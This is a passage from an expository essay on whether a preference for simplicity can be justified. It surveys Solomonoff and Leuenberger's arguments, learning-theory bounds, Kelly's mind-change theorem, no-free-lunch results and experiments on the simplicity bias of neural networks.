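The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders can't rely on both long-run agreement and computable approximations, a dilemma that Sterkenburg endorses. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails to learn some computable patterns. Two approximations can fail on different patterns, so there is no guarantee that they will ever agree. Defenders who rely on long-run agreement must therefore use the exact priors, which nobody can compute, while those who settle for approximations need some other reason to choose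 one machine over another.

It isn't clear what the advice to approximate Solomonoff's method rules out. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation of it for some choice of universal machine and some limit on program length and running time. The machine only has to reach no program other than the one for that method within the limit. Two researchers with opposite forecasts could therefore both be following the advice.

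### Infinite lists

Solomonoff's theorems don't justify the weights, but another argument might. It needs only the rule that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose we list all the hypotheses, of which there are infinitely many, from shortest to longest. At most ten of them can have a probability of 0.1 or more. For any threshold above zero, however low, every hypothesis beyond some point in the list falls below it. Any prior over the whole list must therefore eventually favour the shorter hypotheses.

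The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't depend on length. If we shuffle the list first, the same reasoning shows that any prior must eventually favour the early entries of the shuffled list. Length is special in that only finitely many hypotheses have any given length, so the average probability of a hypothesis of L bits must shrink towards zero as L grows. But this restricts only the average, and a prior can still give 99 percent of its probability to one hypothesis a million bits long.

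A prior must eventually give longer hypotheses less probability, but this can begin beyond any hypothesis that anyone will ever consider. In a prefix code, at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. A prior can give each of them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ and spread the rest over the longer ones. This prior obeys every rule of probability, yet it gives "always 1" the same probability as the hypothesis that switches to 0 at flip 1,048,576.

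### A world made by a random program

A bolder argument is that, if everything we observe is the output of a universal computer running a random program, then the universal prior is the actual probability of each possible world. Anyone who knew this would be right to use it.

The bias towards simplicity appears even though all long inputs are equally probable. A program that is complete after 10 bits produces the same output whatever bits follow, so it accounts for one in 1,024 of all long inputs. A program of 30 bits accounts for about one in a billion. By Levin's coding theorem, the probability that a random input prints a string x and halts is at least 2^(−K(x)) and at most a constant multiple of that, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts.

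This argument does derive a preference for simplicity, but its premise already contains one, because it assumes that random programs generate worlds and that each extra bit halves a program's probability. A universal computer fed with biased flips, or one on which some complicated law has a one-bit program, would produce a different distribution of worlds. Even if a random program did produce our world, "short" would mean short on that unknown computer, and the invariance theorem puts no limit on how far that computer's measure could be from ours.

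Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*, describes two published versions of the premise. In one, a "Great Programmer" runs a simple program that generates all computable universes. In the other, Marcus Hutter assumes that we live in a multiverse of all computable universes. Leuenberger considers both assumptions stronger than necessary.

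### A vote among long programs

Leuenberger also objects to treating all long inputs as equally probable. Most of their bits come after the program has ended and do nothing, so counting every input separately may give short programs an unfair advantage. His own proof tries to avoid this by excluding short programs.

He considers all programs of exactly n bits, for some very large n, that print the past observations o, then a prediction, and then halt. The programs form a prefix code, and each counts as one vote for its prediction. The theorem states that, up to a constant factor, prediction a gets 2^(K(ob) − K(oa)) times as many votes as prediction b, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If the difference is 30 bits, a gets about a billion times as many votes as b, even though every program counted is very long.

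The proof counts these votes by starting with the shortest program that prints o and then a. It adds a short program that states n, along with a fixed routine that makes the computer read up to the nth bit and ignore what it finds there. Arbitrary bits fill the remaining space, and each way of filling it gives a different n-bit program with its own vote for a. If the shortest program for b is one bit longer, it leaves one less bit to fill, so b gets half as many votes from programs of this kind. The rest of the proof uses the Kraft inequality to show that all other programs together can raise the total only by a constant factor.

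The filler bits in this proof have no more effect on the output than the bits that Leuenberger objected to. The vote counts program texts, so one short program is counted an enormous number of times, each time with different filler. If each distinct output had one vote, a and b would get one each.

Leuenberger lists five assumptions. The first three are that scientific models must be reproducible, that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, and that nothing else restricts what counts as a model. The fourth is that the untyped lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, is extremely simple by the standards of common sense. The fifth is that science should be impartial, but impartiality alone can't justify treating a share of the votes as a probability of being true. Giving each program text one vote is impartial between texts of equal length in one language, but giving one vote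 to each output, or to each program in another language, would also be impartial and could produce a different winner. Leuenberger accepts Sterkenburg's conclusion that the argument from Solomonoff's convergence theorem was circular, but his own proof replaces the missing premise with a uniform prior over long programs.

The constant factor is also a practical problem. Leuenberger expects it to be hundreds of bits, enough to outweigh a 30-bit difference. He argues that it cancels out, because there is no reason to expect a larger error for one prediction than for the other. He then considers an objection. If each vote count is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, then in one case in four the errors will turn a 30-bit lead for a into a 170-bit lead for b. The probability of b should then be about 25 percent rather than one in a billion.

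Leuenberger replies that a and b need not be the only possible predictions, so b could be more probable than a and still be very improbable. But sometimes they are the only two, as when predicting whether the next bit will be a 0 or a 1. Then if b is more probable than a, its probability is above one half, and the objection stands.

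## Does preferring simplicity improve prediction?

The arguments for the universal prior depend on a premise about which worlds are probable. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits past cases will also be right about new ones, needs no such premise. In its standard problem, a learner sees examples with yes-or-no answers, such as river-camera photographs labelled as showing a sea bass or not, and chooses a hypothesis for labelling new ones. The theory assumes that old and new examples come independently from the same source, but not that the source is simple.

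### A bound for a finite list

Suppose a researcher lists N hypotheses before seeing any data, and one of them labels all m examples correctly. *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, relies on a short argument about how often that hypothesis will be wrong on new cases.

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It labels all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such hypotheses on the list, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives:

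ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m, where N is the number of hypotheses and m is the number of examples. For 2²⁰ hypotheses, 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, ln N is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the error rate is at most 16.9 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.7 percent. Cutting the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in a million raises the bound only to 2.8 percent.

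Limiting descriptions to k bits in a prefix code gives a list of at most 2ᵏ hypotheses. With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the bound grows quickly with the limit:

| Longest description allowed | Highest error rate for a perfect fit |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.7% |
| 100 bits | 7.2% |
| 500 bits | 35% |
| 1,000 bits | 70% (worse than guessing) |

The formula links prediction to compression. A k-bit hypothesis that reproduces m yes-or-no answers compresses them from m bits to k, and its error rate on new cases is at most about 0.69 × k/m, plus a small term that depends on the confidence level required. A 1,000-bit hypothesis that reproduces 10,000 answers is therefore wrong on at most about 7 percent of new cases.

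Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits the data can take an impractical amount of computation, but Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner doesn't need the shortest one. Their "Occam algorithms", which *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) describes as weak approximations to that search, may return longer hypotheses as the sample grows, as long as the length grows more slowly than the sample. Suppose the true rule takes 100 bits and the algorithm returns a hypothesis of 100 × √m bits, where m is the number of examples. With a million examples, the hypothesis is 100,000 bits long and its error rate is at most 6.9 percent. With 100 million examples, it is a million bits long, but the bound on its error rate falls to 0.7 percent.

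In the *Occam's Razor* chapter of their textbook, Kearns and Vazirani call this a formal justification of the Occam principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

### A short list does the work

The derivation uses the number of hypotheses, not their length. Judea Pearl, who studied the same connection in 1978, wrote that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", since any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

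Limiting the length of rules is only one way to get a short list. The example of the 15 rules with enormous serial numbers comes from *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. He adds that a researcher could get the same effect by considering only elaborate rules, provided they all follow one style of elaboration.

The 95 percent guarantee limits how often a bad hypothesis fits all the examples by chance. It doesn't give the probability that a particular perfect fit is a fluke, which depends on how common learnable sources are. If coin flips decide the labels, for example, every hypothesis is wrong about half of the new cases, so any perfect fit is a fluke. To trust the hypothesis in hand, a researcher needs a further assumption, such as that nothing very improbable has just happened.

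### Counting patterns instead of hypotheses

Many useful classes of hypotheses are infinite. If the learner measures the size and brightness of the object in each photograph, infinitely many straight lines could divide sea bass from everything else, so the formula with ln N is useless. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of hypotheses with the number of patterns of labels they can produce on a sample.

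A class of hypotheses shatters a set of cases if, for every possible way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rules that count a patient as ill above some cut-off temperature have VC dimension 1. They can give a single patient either label, but if two patients have different temperatures, no cut-off makes the cooler one ill and the hotter one healthy. Straight lines in a plane, with either side labelled yes, have VC dimension 3. They can produce every labelling of the corners of a triangle, but no line puts two opposite corners of a square on one side and the other two on the other. Any other arrangement of four points also has some labelling that no line can produce.

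VC dimension usually rises with the number of parameters, but the family of sine curves has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Each curve labels a number x as yes if sin(αx) is positive and no otherwise. For example, the curve with α = 10,011π labels the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 as no, yes, yes, no and yes. If we write 10,011 as 010011, skip the final 1 and read from right to left, each 1 stands for a no and each 0 for a yes. The same method works for any labels on any number of such points. The parameter needs one more digit for each additional label, so the family can fit any labels on these points without compressing them.

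The central theorem of the field says that finite VC dimension is exactly what learning from a class requires. The training error of a hypothesis is the share of the examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the share of new cases it will get wrong. If a class has a finite VC dimension d, the two are close for all its hypotheses at once, whatever the source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most:

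c × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m]

Here c is a constant. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists for any number of examples.

These guarantees must hold for the worst possible source, so they can require a lot of data. A 1989 bound by Blumer and colleagues requires about 3,900 examples to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that a line that correctly classifies all of those points in the plane has an error rate of at most 5 percent. By 1992, experiments had shown that learners often need far fewer examples.

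### Structural risk minimization

A researcher may not know how flexible a class the problem needs. Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, lets the data help decide. Before seeing any data, the researcher chooses a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, such as polynomials of rising degree, and gives class n a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The method then picks the hypothesis with the lowest total of:

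training error + c × √[(VC dimension of Hₙ − ln w(n) − ln δ) ÷ m]

The first term measures how well a hypothesis fits the training data. The second is the largest amount by which training error could plausibly understate true error for a hypothesis from that class. Suppose two classes have equal weights, and the best hypothesis in each has the training error shown below at every sample size. For illustration, c is 1 and δ is 0.05.

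| VC dimension | Training error | Total with 10,000 examples | Total with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 15.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 9% | 19.2% | 10.0% |

The method selects the simpler class with 10,000 examples and the more flexible one with a million, even though the true source is the same in both cases.

By the Kraft inequality, each weight w(n) corresponds to a codeword of length −log₂ w(n) naming class n. When each hypothesis is its own class, only the weights matter, and setting them by description length penalises long hypotheses. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David presents this as a formal justification of Occam's razor, but adds that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". Any other weights chosen before seeing the data would have their own guarantee.

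### From guarantees to a rule of method

Sterkenburg rejected the argument from Solomonoff's convergence theorem, but he uses these results to defend a preference for simplicity in two papers, both titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. In the first (2025), he argues that learners should want a guarantee that training error indicates true error, because such a guarantee also ensures that the best-fitting hypothesis is close to the best in the class. They can have this guarantee only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension makes it stronger. He concludes that they should make the class as simple as their knowledge of the problem allows.

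That last condition matters because the simplest class contains a single hypothesis and leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee is about finding the best hypothesis in the class, which may still predict badly. Someone who knows little about the problem may need a class so flexible that the guarantee is useless.

The second paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), deals with that situation. The class of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension, so choosing the best-fitting polynomial has no guarantee. Structural risk minimization still provides one, but the learner has to give up some fit for simplicity, and the guarantee's strength depends on which class in the sequence the chosen polynomial comes from. Sterkenburg proves that choosing by fit alone cannot give this kind of guarantee for any class with infinite VC dimension. The proof leaves open whether some method that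 doesn't penalise complexity could, and Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation as a candidate.

Sterkenburg argues that even someone who doesn't expect the world to be simple has reason to prefer simpler classes, because the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. Suppose there are 100 nested hypothesis classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Choosing by fit alone from the largest class gives a penalty proportional to √(100 + 3). Structural risk minimization with equal weights adds ln 100, or about 4.6, under the square root because it also chooses among the 100 classes. If the best hypothesis first appears in the 25th class, the penalty is proportional to √(25 + 4.6 + 3), which is 44 percent smaller. If it first appears in the 100th, the penalty is 2 percent larger. Structural risk minimization gives the stronger guarantee whenever the best hypothesis first appears in one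 of the first 95 classes.

If the guarantee for the largest class was already too weak to be useful, the new one, which is 2 percent worse, is too weak as well. Sterkenburg replies that the method also helps learners notice when their classes don't suit the problem. Training error is a good guide to true error in the early classes, so a high training error there is a sign that the class is wrong for the problem. Another sign is that the method chooses from a late class. In either case, the learner has reason to start again with different classes.

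This seems to be a sound argument for simplicity as a method. It doesn't require simple hypotheses to be more probable, and it explains why the preference should weaken as data accumulate. But the argument supports a preference for classes with low capacity, and Sterkenburg accepts that the theory supplies no formal link to the simplicity of individual hypotheses. A sequence that begins with a small class of complicated hypotheses would have the same guarantees. The researcher also has to fix the sequence before seeing the data, since otherwise the first class could be a single hypothesis made to fit them.

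### Herrmann's anti-Occam algorithm

Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that Occam algorithms give no support to Occam's razor. His "anti-Occam" algorithm considers only the most complex hypotheses in a finite class, but the same number of hypotheses as an Occam algorithm. The same calculation applies, so it needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm. Herrmann recognises that these hypotheses might not include the true rule, but argues that Occam algorithms have the same problem. He argues that both need an unstated assumption that the hypotheses they consider include one similar enough to the truth.

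Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Occam algorithms need no such assumption. The permitted length is always at least that of the true rule, so the true rule is on the list. A learner who doesn't know that length can start with the shortest hypotheses and keep raising the limit, eventually reaching any rule that has a finite description. A learner can't do the same starting from the most complex hypotheses, because a hypothesis may have infinitely many descriptions, with no longest one to start from. Shalizi thinks it unfair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined on these grounds, and considers them well defined but dependent on the language of description, as Occam algorithms are.

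The reply is right that ordering hypotheses by length helps, but it helps with searching. Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could replace length. The search can also be very long. If the true rule takes a million bits, the bound requires about 14 million examples to ensure an error rate of 5 percent.

Compression makes good prediction likely. Herrmann also says that a result in the opposite direction, from learnability to Occam algorithms, would be more interesting. Board and Pitt had proved one in 1990 for many kinds of rule. Roughly, if a learner can find a rule that is nearly right, we can attach a list of the examples it gets wrong. The rule and its exceptions together fit the whole sample, and they are short if the exceptions are few. So for these kinds of rule, a learner that predicts well can be used to compress the sample.

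Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't think this justifies believing simple hypotheses, since it doesn't show that an Occam algorithm is better than any other successful learner. They agree with Herrmann on that point, but think Occam algorithms are still useful in practice when little is known about the problem. They suggest that the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose", which specialists know not to take literally.

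### Simple worlds and complex worlds

In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco examined how a preference for simplicity performs when the truth is complex. They took two classes with no hypotheses in common, one of low and one of high VC dimension. In a "simple world" the data come from a hypothesis in the first class plus noise, and in a "complex world" from one in the second. They calculated how many examples would ensure that a learner chooses from the correct class. The bound is better for structural risk minimization in the simple world and for choosing by fit alone in the complex world.

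Sterkenburg accepts the general lesson that the guarantees depend on how well the chosen classes match the problem. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues also say that the simplicity penalty provably slows learning in a complex world, but their comparison doesn't prove this. They compared upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and a method with a worse bound may still do better in practice. They also scored learners on choosing from the correct class, while the argument from learning theory is about predicting accurately. With little data, a learner can predict better using a hypothesis from the wrong class.

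The philosopher John Norton goes further, arguing that appeals to simplicity only stand in for particular facts about the subject. If so, a preference for simplicity works only where those facts hold. Sterkenburg answers that structural risk minimization can approach the lowest possible error rate for any source, provided that the classes together can approximate every rule. This is true but weak support, because the theorem sets no limit on how many examples the learner may need. If the possible cases can be listed, even a learner who memorises the examples and answers "no" to everything else will approach the lowest possible error rate. The calculation with 100 classes is a better answer to Norton, because it applies to a fixed amount of data.

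### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general advantage for simplicity. Suppose there are eight possible cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen the answers to five. The other three answers have eight possible combinations. If all eight combinations are equally probable, every method gets 1.5 of the three right on average, whether it prefers simple or complex hypotheses. Pedro Domingos concluded in 1999 that for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is.

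This rules out a justification that works for every source. But giving all sets of answers equal probability amounts to assuming that fair coin flips decide them, so past answers give no information about future ones. The finite-class bound is consistent with this. If coin flips decided the answers to 1,000 examples, the chance that any of 2²⁰ hypotheses would fit them all is at most 2⁻⁹⁸⁰, so the learner would almost certainly find none that did and would have no reason to expect good predictions.

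Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes general procedures from particular applications of them. A later version of the theorem, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, shows that every fixed choice of class fails on some source where another would succeed. But the general procedure of choosing a class that suits the problem, and then the best-fitting hypothesis in it, keeps its guarantee relative to that class. The learner still needs some knowledge of the problem, which a preference for simplicity can't replace.

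### Noise and bias

Low capacity protects against random errors in the data but not against systematic ones, because the examples then come from the wrong source. If the person labelling the photographs always mistakes a certain kind of trout for sea bass, a learner limited to simple hypotheses will learn the mistake, and more photographs will only reinforce it.

McIntyre's *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026) uses this distinction against philosophers who cite the success of simple models in science to defend simple philosophical theories. Preferring simple models has strong scientific support where complex models would fit noise. But philosophers' data are largely intuitions, and McIntyre argues that when these are unreliable, the cause is typically bias rather than noise. Philosophers therefore need a preference for simplicity that holds even without noise, and McIntyre finds only weak scientific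 support for that.

### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that arguments about noise miss the point because they concern prediction, and a simple model can predict better even when we know that the truth is complex. Predictions from past data may also fail once people act on them and change the source of the data. Kelly's *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007) offers a different argument. It is about finding the true theory, and it works without any randomness.

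Suppose a researcher wants to know which powers of x appear in a polynomial law, using measurements that become more precise over time but are never exact. If the law is a sloping line, precise enough measurements will eventually rule out a constant, but if the law is a constant, any finite set of measurements will also be consistent with a line of slight enough slope. Kelly calls the detection of a further term an effect. An effect can take arbitrarily long to appear, and it appears only if the law contains the term. A theory is simpler if it involves fewer effects, and the number of effects is finite.

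Many strategies eventually reach the truth, including some that begin with a very complex theory, so Kelly compares them by the false answers they give, the number of times they change their answer, and how late the changes come. Suppose one researcher always reports exactly the effects seen so far, while another begins by guessing that there is one effect. If no effect appears, the second researcher must eventually switch to "none", or they would never reach the truth when there are none to find. An effect could still appear after that and force a second change, whereas the first researcher would change only once.

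| Effects that really exist | Most changes of mind, simplest theory first | Most changes of mind, guessing one effect first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

Kelly proves that a strategy is efficient in this sense if and only if a researcher following it never gives an answer other than the simplest one compatible with the data, and keeps that answer for as long as it remains the simplest. The researcher may decline to answer at first. The proof doesn't use prior probabilities.

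The result depends on comparing worst cases. If the effect appears early, a researcher who guessed that it exists never has to change their mind, while one who started with the simplest theory changes once. Kelly shows that the guesser can also do better on average. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that no effect exists, a 60 percent chance that it appears before the guesser would give up, and a 10 percent chance that it appears later. The guesser changes their mind 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 times on average, and the other researcher 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 times. Starting with the simplest theory gives the lower average against every such guesser only if that theory has a probability of at least one half. That would assume the simplest theory is likely to be true, so Kelly rests the argument on the worst case.

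In his working notes *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, calls Kelly's argument nearly the only justification of the razor he knows that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. He doesn't find parts of how Kelly and his collaborators define "complexity" and "faster" fully convincing, but he expects that they can fix this.

Kelly's result depends on both definitions for much of its force. Kelly has to compare strategies separately for worlds with the same number of effects, because over all possible worlds every strategy's worst case is infinitely many changes of mind. The theorem also assumes a list of what counts as an effect. For polynomials the list isn't arbitrary, since measurements can show that a coefficient differs from zero but never that it equals zero exactly. In a subject without such a clear asymmetry, two researchers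 could both follow Kelly's advice and still disagree about which theory is simplest.

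## Neural networks with weaker and stronger biases towards simple functions

Learning theory's guarantees depend on limiting the capacity of a class of models, and neural networks have an enormous capacity. They often have many more parameters than training examples, and they can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. The guarantees are therefore too weak to be of much use, yet networks usually predict new cases well. The statistician Leo Breiman listed this among the field's unanswered questions in 1995, and researchers still don't agree on an explanation.

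Neural networks may succeed because they rarely represent complicated functions, even though they can. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the networks' bias towards simple functions and observing the effect on their predictions. Earlier studies had found such a bias but usually couldn't change it much, so another property of the networks might have explained their success.

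### All the yes-or-no functions of seven bits

In the main experiment, each input is a string of seven binary digits, so there are 128 possible inputs. A function gives each input a 0 or a 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. We can write any of them as a string of its 128 outputs, in the numerical order of the inputs. For example, the function that copies the first digit of the input is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones.

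The network has ten layers of 40 units. Each unit multiplies the signals from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and squashes the total into the range from −1 to 1. With the right weights, the network can produce any of the 2¹²⁸ functions.

Training starts from random weights, and the researchers controlled the bias by changing the typical size of those weights. At a weight scale of 1, similar inputs produce fairly similar signals throughout the network. At a scale of 8, each layer magnifies small differences, so after ten layers two inputs that differ in one digit can produce almost unrelated signals. In the theoretical limit of very large weights and very many layers, the network's answers to different inputs behave like separate coin flips, so every function is equally probable.

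To estimate the bias at each scale, the researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions the untrained network produced. A function's prior probability is the share of networks that produce it. Simple functions were more probable than complex ones at both scales, but the difference was much smaller at a scale of 8.

They then picked a target function and trained the networks on 64 of its 128 answers until the networks got all 64 right. They used the other 64 answers as the test. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with any 64 training answers, and only one of those also gets all the test answers right. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each target, with new random weights each time.

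For simple targets, networks with a scale of 1 made far fewer test errors than those with a scale of 8. The networks with a scale of 1 most often settled on a function a little simpler than the target, while those with the larger weights typically settled on one more complex than the target. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which picks at random from all the functions that fit the training answers, did no better than chance.

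### Probability against numbers

At a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias wasn't strong enough to outweigh the much greater number of complex functions. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, for the same reason that there are few short codewords. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues found almost exactly this at a scale of 1.

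Suppose instead that the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K). A particular function of 20 bits is then 2⁹⁰ times as probable as a particular function of 120 bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of 120 bits, so the network is about a thousand times as likely to produce some function of 120 bits as some function of 20 bits.

Training then eliminates the functions that don't fit. A function unrelated to the target matches 64 training answers with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so unrelated functions keep about 2⁻⁶⁴ of their total prior probability. The target ends up more probable than all of them combined only if its prior probability is larger than that. The table gives a rough estimate of how complex the target can be and still meet this condition, assuming there are exactly 2ᴷ functions of each complexity K from 0 to 128 bits.

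| Prior probability of a function | Most complex target that stands out after 64 examples |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 2^(−K) | About 57 bits |
| Proportional to 2^(−0.9K) | About 53 bits |
| Proportional to 2^(−0.8K) | About 44 bits |
| Proportional to 2^(−0.6K) | About 18 bits |
| Proportional to 2^(−0.5K) | None |

The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* describes the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. In the journal version, the bias "exactly counteracts" it. According to the table, the cancellation doesn't have to be exact when the examples cover half of all possible inputs, although any weakening of the bias makes some targets impossible to learn. The cancellation has to be closer to exact when the examples cover a smaller share. With 1,000 examples from a million possible inputs, the exponent would have to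 be above about 0.999.

The researchers tested this explanation by predicting the results of training from the untrained networks. For each level of complexity, they took the five most accurate functions they found, averaged their chances of fitting all the training examples, and multiplied this average by the prior probability of that level. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that the trained networks learned, for simple and complex targets and for different numbers of examples. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions averaged 2.26 between the networks with small and large weights, but less than 0.3 between each kind and its prediction. Statistical tests still detected a difference between prediction and result in nearly every case, but the close match is good evidence that most of the bias exists before training starts.

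They also tried a hard limit on complexity in place of a bias, discarding every learned function above a chosen limit. With 100 training examples, the error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error rose in proportion to the limit, as expected from the bound for a finite list of hypotheses. The error of networks with a scale of 1 hardly changed, because they rarely learned the more complex functions. A suitable bias can therefore replace a limit without requiring knowledge of the target's complexity.

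### What counted as complex

The researchers replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute based on the Lempel-Ziv method of compressing files. It counts the distinct patterns in a function's 128 answers from left to right, then from right to left. The score is the average of the two counts multiplied by 7. A string of all 0s or all 1s gets the minimum score of 7.

The score isn't literally a number of bits, since the highest observed was 179 and 128 bits are enough to write out any of these functions. The score also depends on the order of the inputs. The researchers defend numerical order by arguing that a more complicated order would itself take bits to describe.

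They repeated the comparison with two other measures, one based only on the proportions of 0s and 1s and the other on the length of a logical formula for the function. Both gave the same broad contrast between small and large weights, but the measures can rank individual functions differently. For example, the string 010101… has a low Lempel-Ziv score but the highest possible complexity on the measure based on proportions.

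The networks' bias doesn't closely match any simple idea of description length either. In a smaller experiment with inputs of five binary digits, described in the *Supplementary Information*, one function answers 1 whenever the last two digits are the same. It is easy to describe and has a low Lempel-Ziv score, but none of the 100 million random networks produced it. After training on 16 of its 32 answers, the networks didn't predict the rest well, though they learned the same rule with seven digits and 100 training examples. The experiment therefore shows that networks favour functions that are mostly simple by several measures, but not that they favour whatever has the shortest description.

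The networks did even worse on parity, the function that depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. With five digits, they predicted it less accurately than chance. Losses like this one must balance the gains on other functions, according to the no-free-lunch theorems. Most functions are close to the maximum complexity, so a very small loss on each of them can balance large gains on the few simple ones. Those gains help in practice only if the targets we meet are mostly simple, and this experiment can't show whether they are, because the researchers chose the targets.

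### From seven bits to images

One of the journal's reviewers called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and said nobody uses such a network in practice. In their reply in the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet that physicists use because it still shows how magnetism arises. They also added an experiment with 128 binary digits. Networks with small weights learned to copy the first digit, but none learned the most complex functions from the available data.

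The researchers also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger weights and more layers again led to more errors. When they randomised a quarter or half of the training labels for the handwritten digits, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler networks shrank. Since they couldn't list all the possible functions of an image, they measured complexity by how often a small change to an image changed the network's answer.

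The experiments with images support the same explanation but can't test it as strictly, because the researchers couldn't calculate the predicted results of training. The experiments also don't show why some successful networks do better than others. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large language models comes from further biases that arise during training.

### When the simplest pattern is misleading

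The researchers weren't able to make the bias much stronger than it was at a scale of 1, so they couldn't observe how too strong a bias would fail. But a network with an ordinary bias can also go wrong if the training data contain a simple pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, most photographs of water birds have water in the background. A network that learns to look for water will do well on similar photographs but misclassify a duck standing in a field.

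*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum description length to predict when a network will rely on such a shortcut. In the first task, a network has to say whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape always gives the right answer. Its colour is easier to learn, but matches the right answer in 75 percent of the training images.

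In a two-part code, a colour rule that is right 75 percent of the time leaves 0.81 bits to encode per answer. If the shape rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter total once there are more than about 1,230 examples. If the colour rule were right 90 percent of the time, it would leave only 0.47 bits per answer, and the shape rule would need about 2,130 examples to give the shorter total.

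In line with this calculation, the networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. The researchers checked this by shuffling the colours or the shapes among the test images and measuring how much accuracy fell.

In the second task, more data made the networks less reliable. Shape gave the right answer at most 85 percent of the time, because 15 percent of the labels had been flipped. The images came in equal numbers from two sources with opposite colour codes, so colour alone was useless. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 watermarks belonging to its source. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify the source, read the colour correctly and get every label right, including the flipped ones. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples, but switched to the watermarks when they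 had many. The watermark rule would fail on images from a new source.

A bias towards simple rules thus led the networks to learn the wrong feature in the first task, but kept them using the right one for a while in the second. As in the experiment with seven binary digits, how much the bias helped depended on whether the rules it favoured also held for the new cases. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a network from learning an unreliable complex rule.

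Their measure of complexity is also relative to the network. Using prequential coding, they trained networks on more and more images in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits caused by bad early predictions. In this sense, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains that this kind of code length is only an upper bound on the shortest description. A full count would also include the bits that describe the learning method.

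This makes the result less general than it may seem. If speed of learning defines simplicity, it isn't surprising that networks with little data use simple features. The stronger evidence is that the researchers could predict which feature the networks would use when features competed, based on separate measurements of each one. They tested many versions of the tasks, varying how reliable the colours and shapes were and how many watermarks there were. The predicted and actual numbers of examples at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

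The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually, using both features for a while. The tests also used small networks and features that the researchers could separate cleanly, which is rarely possible with real photographs.

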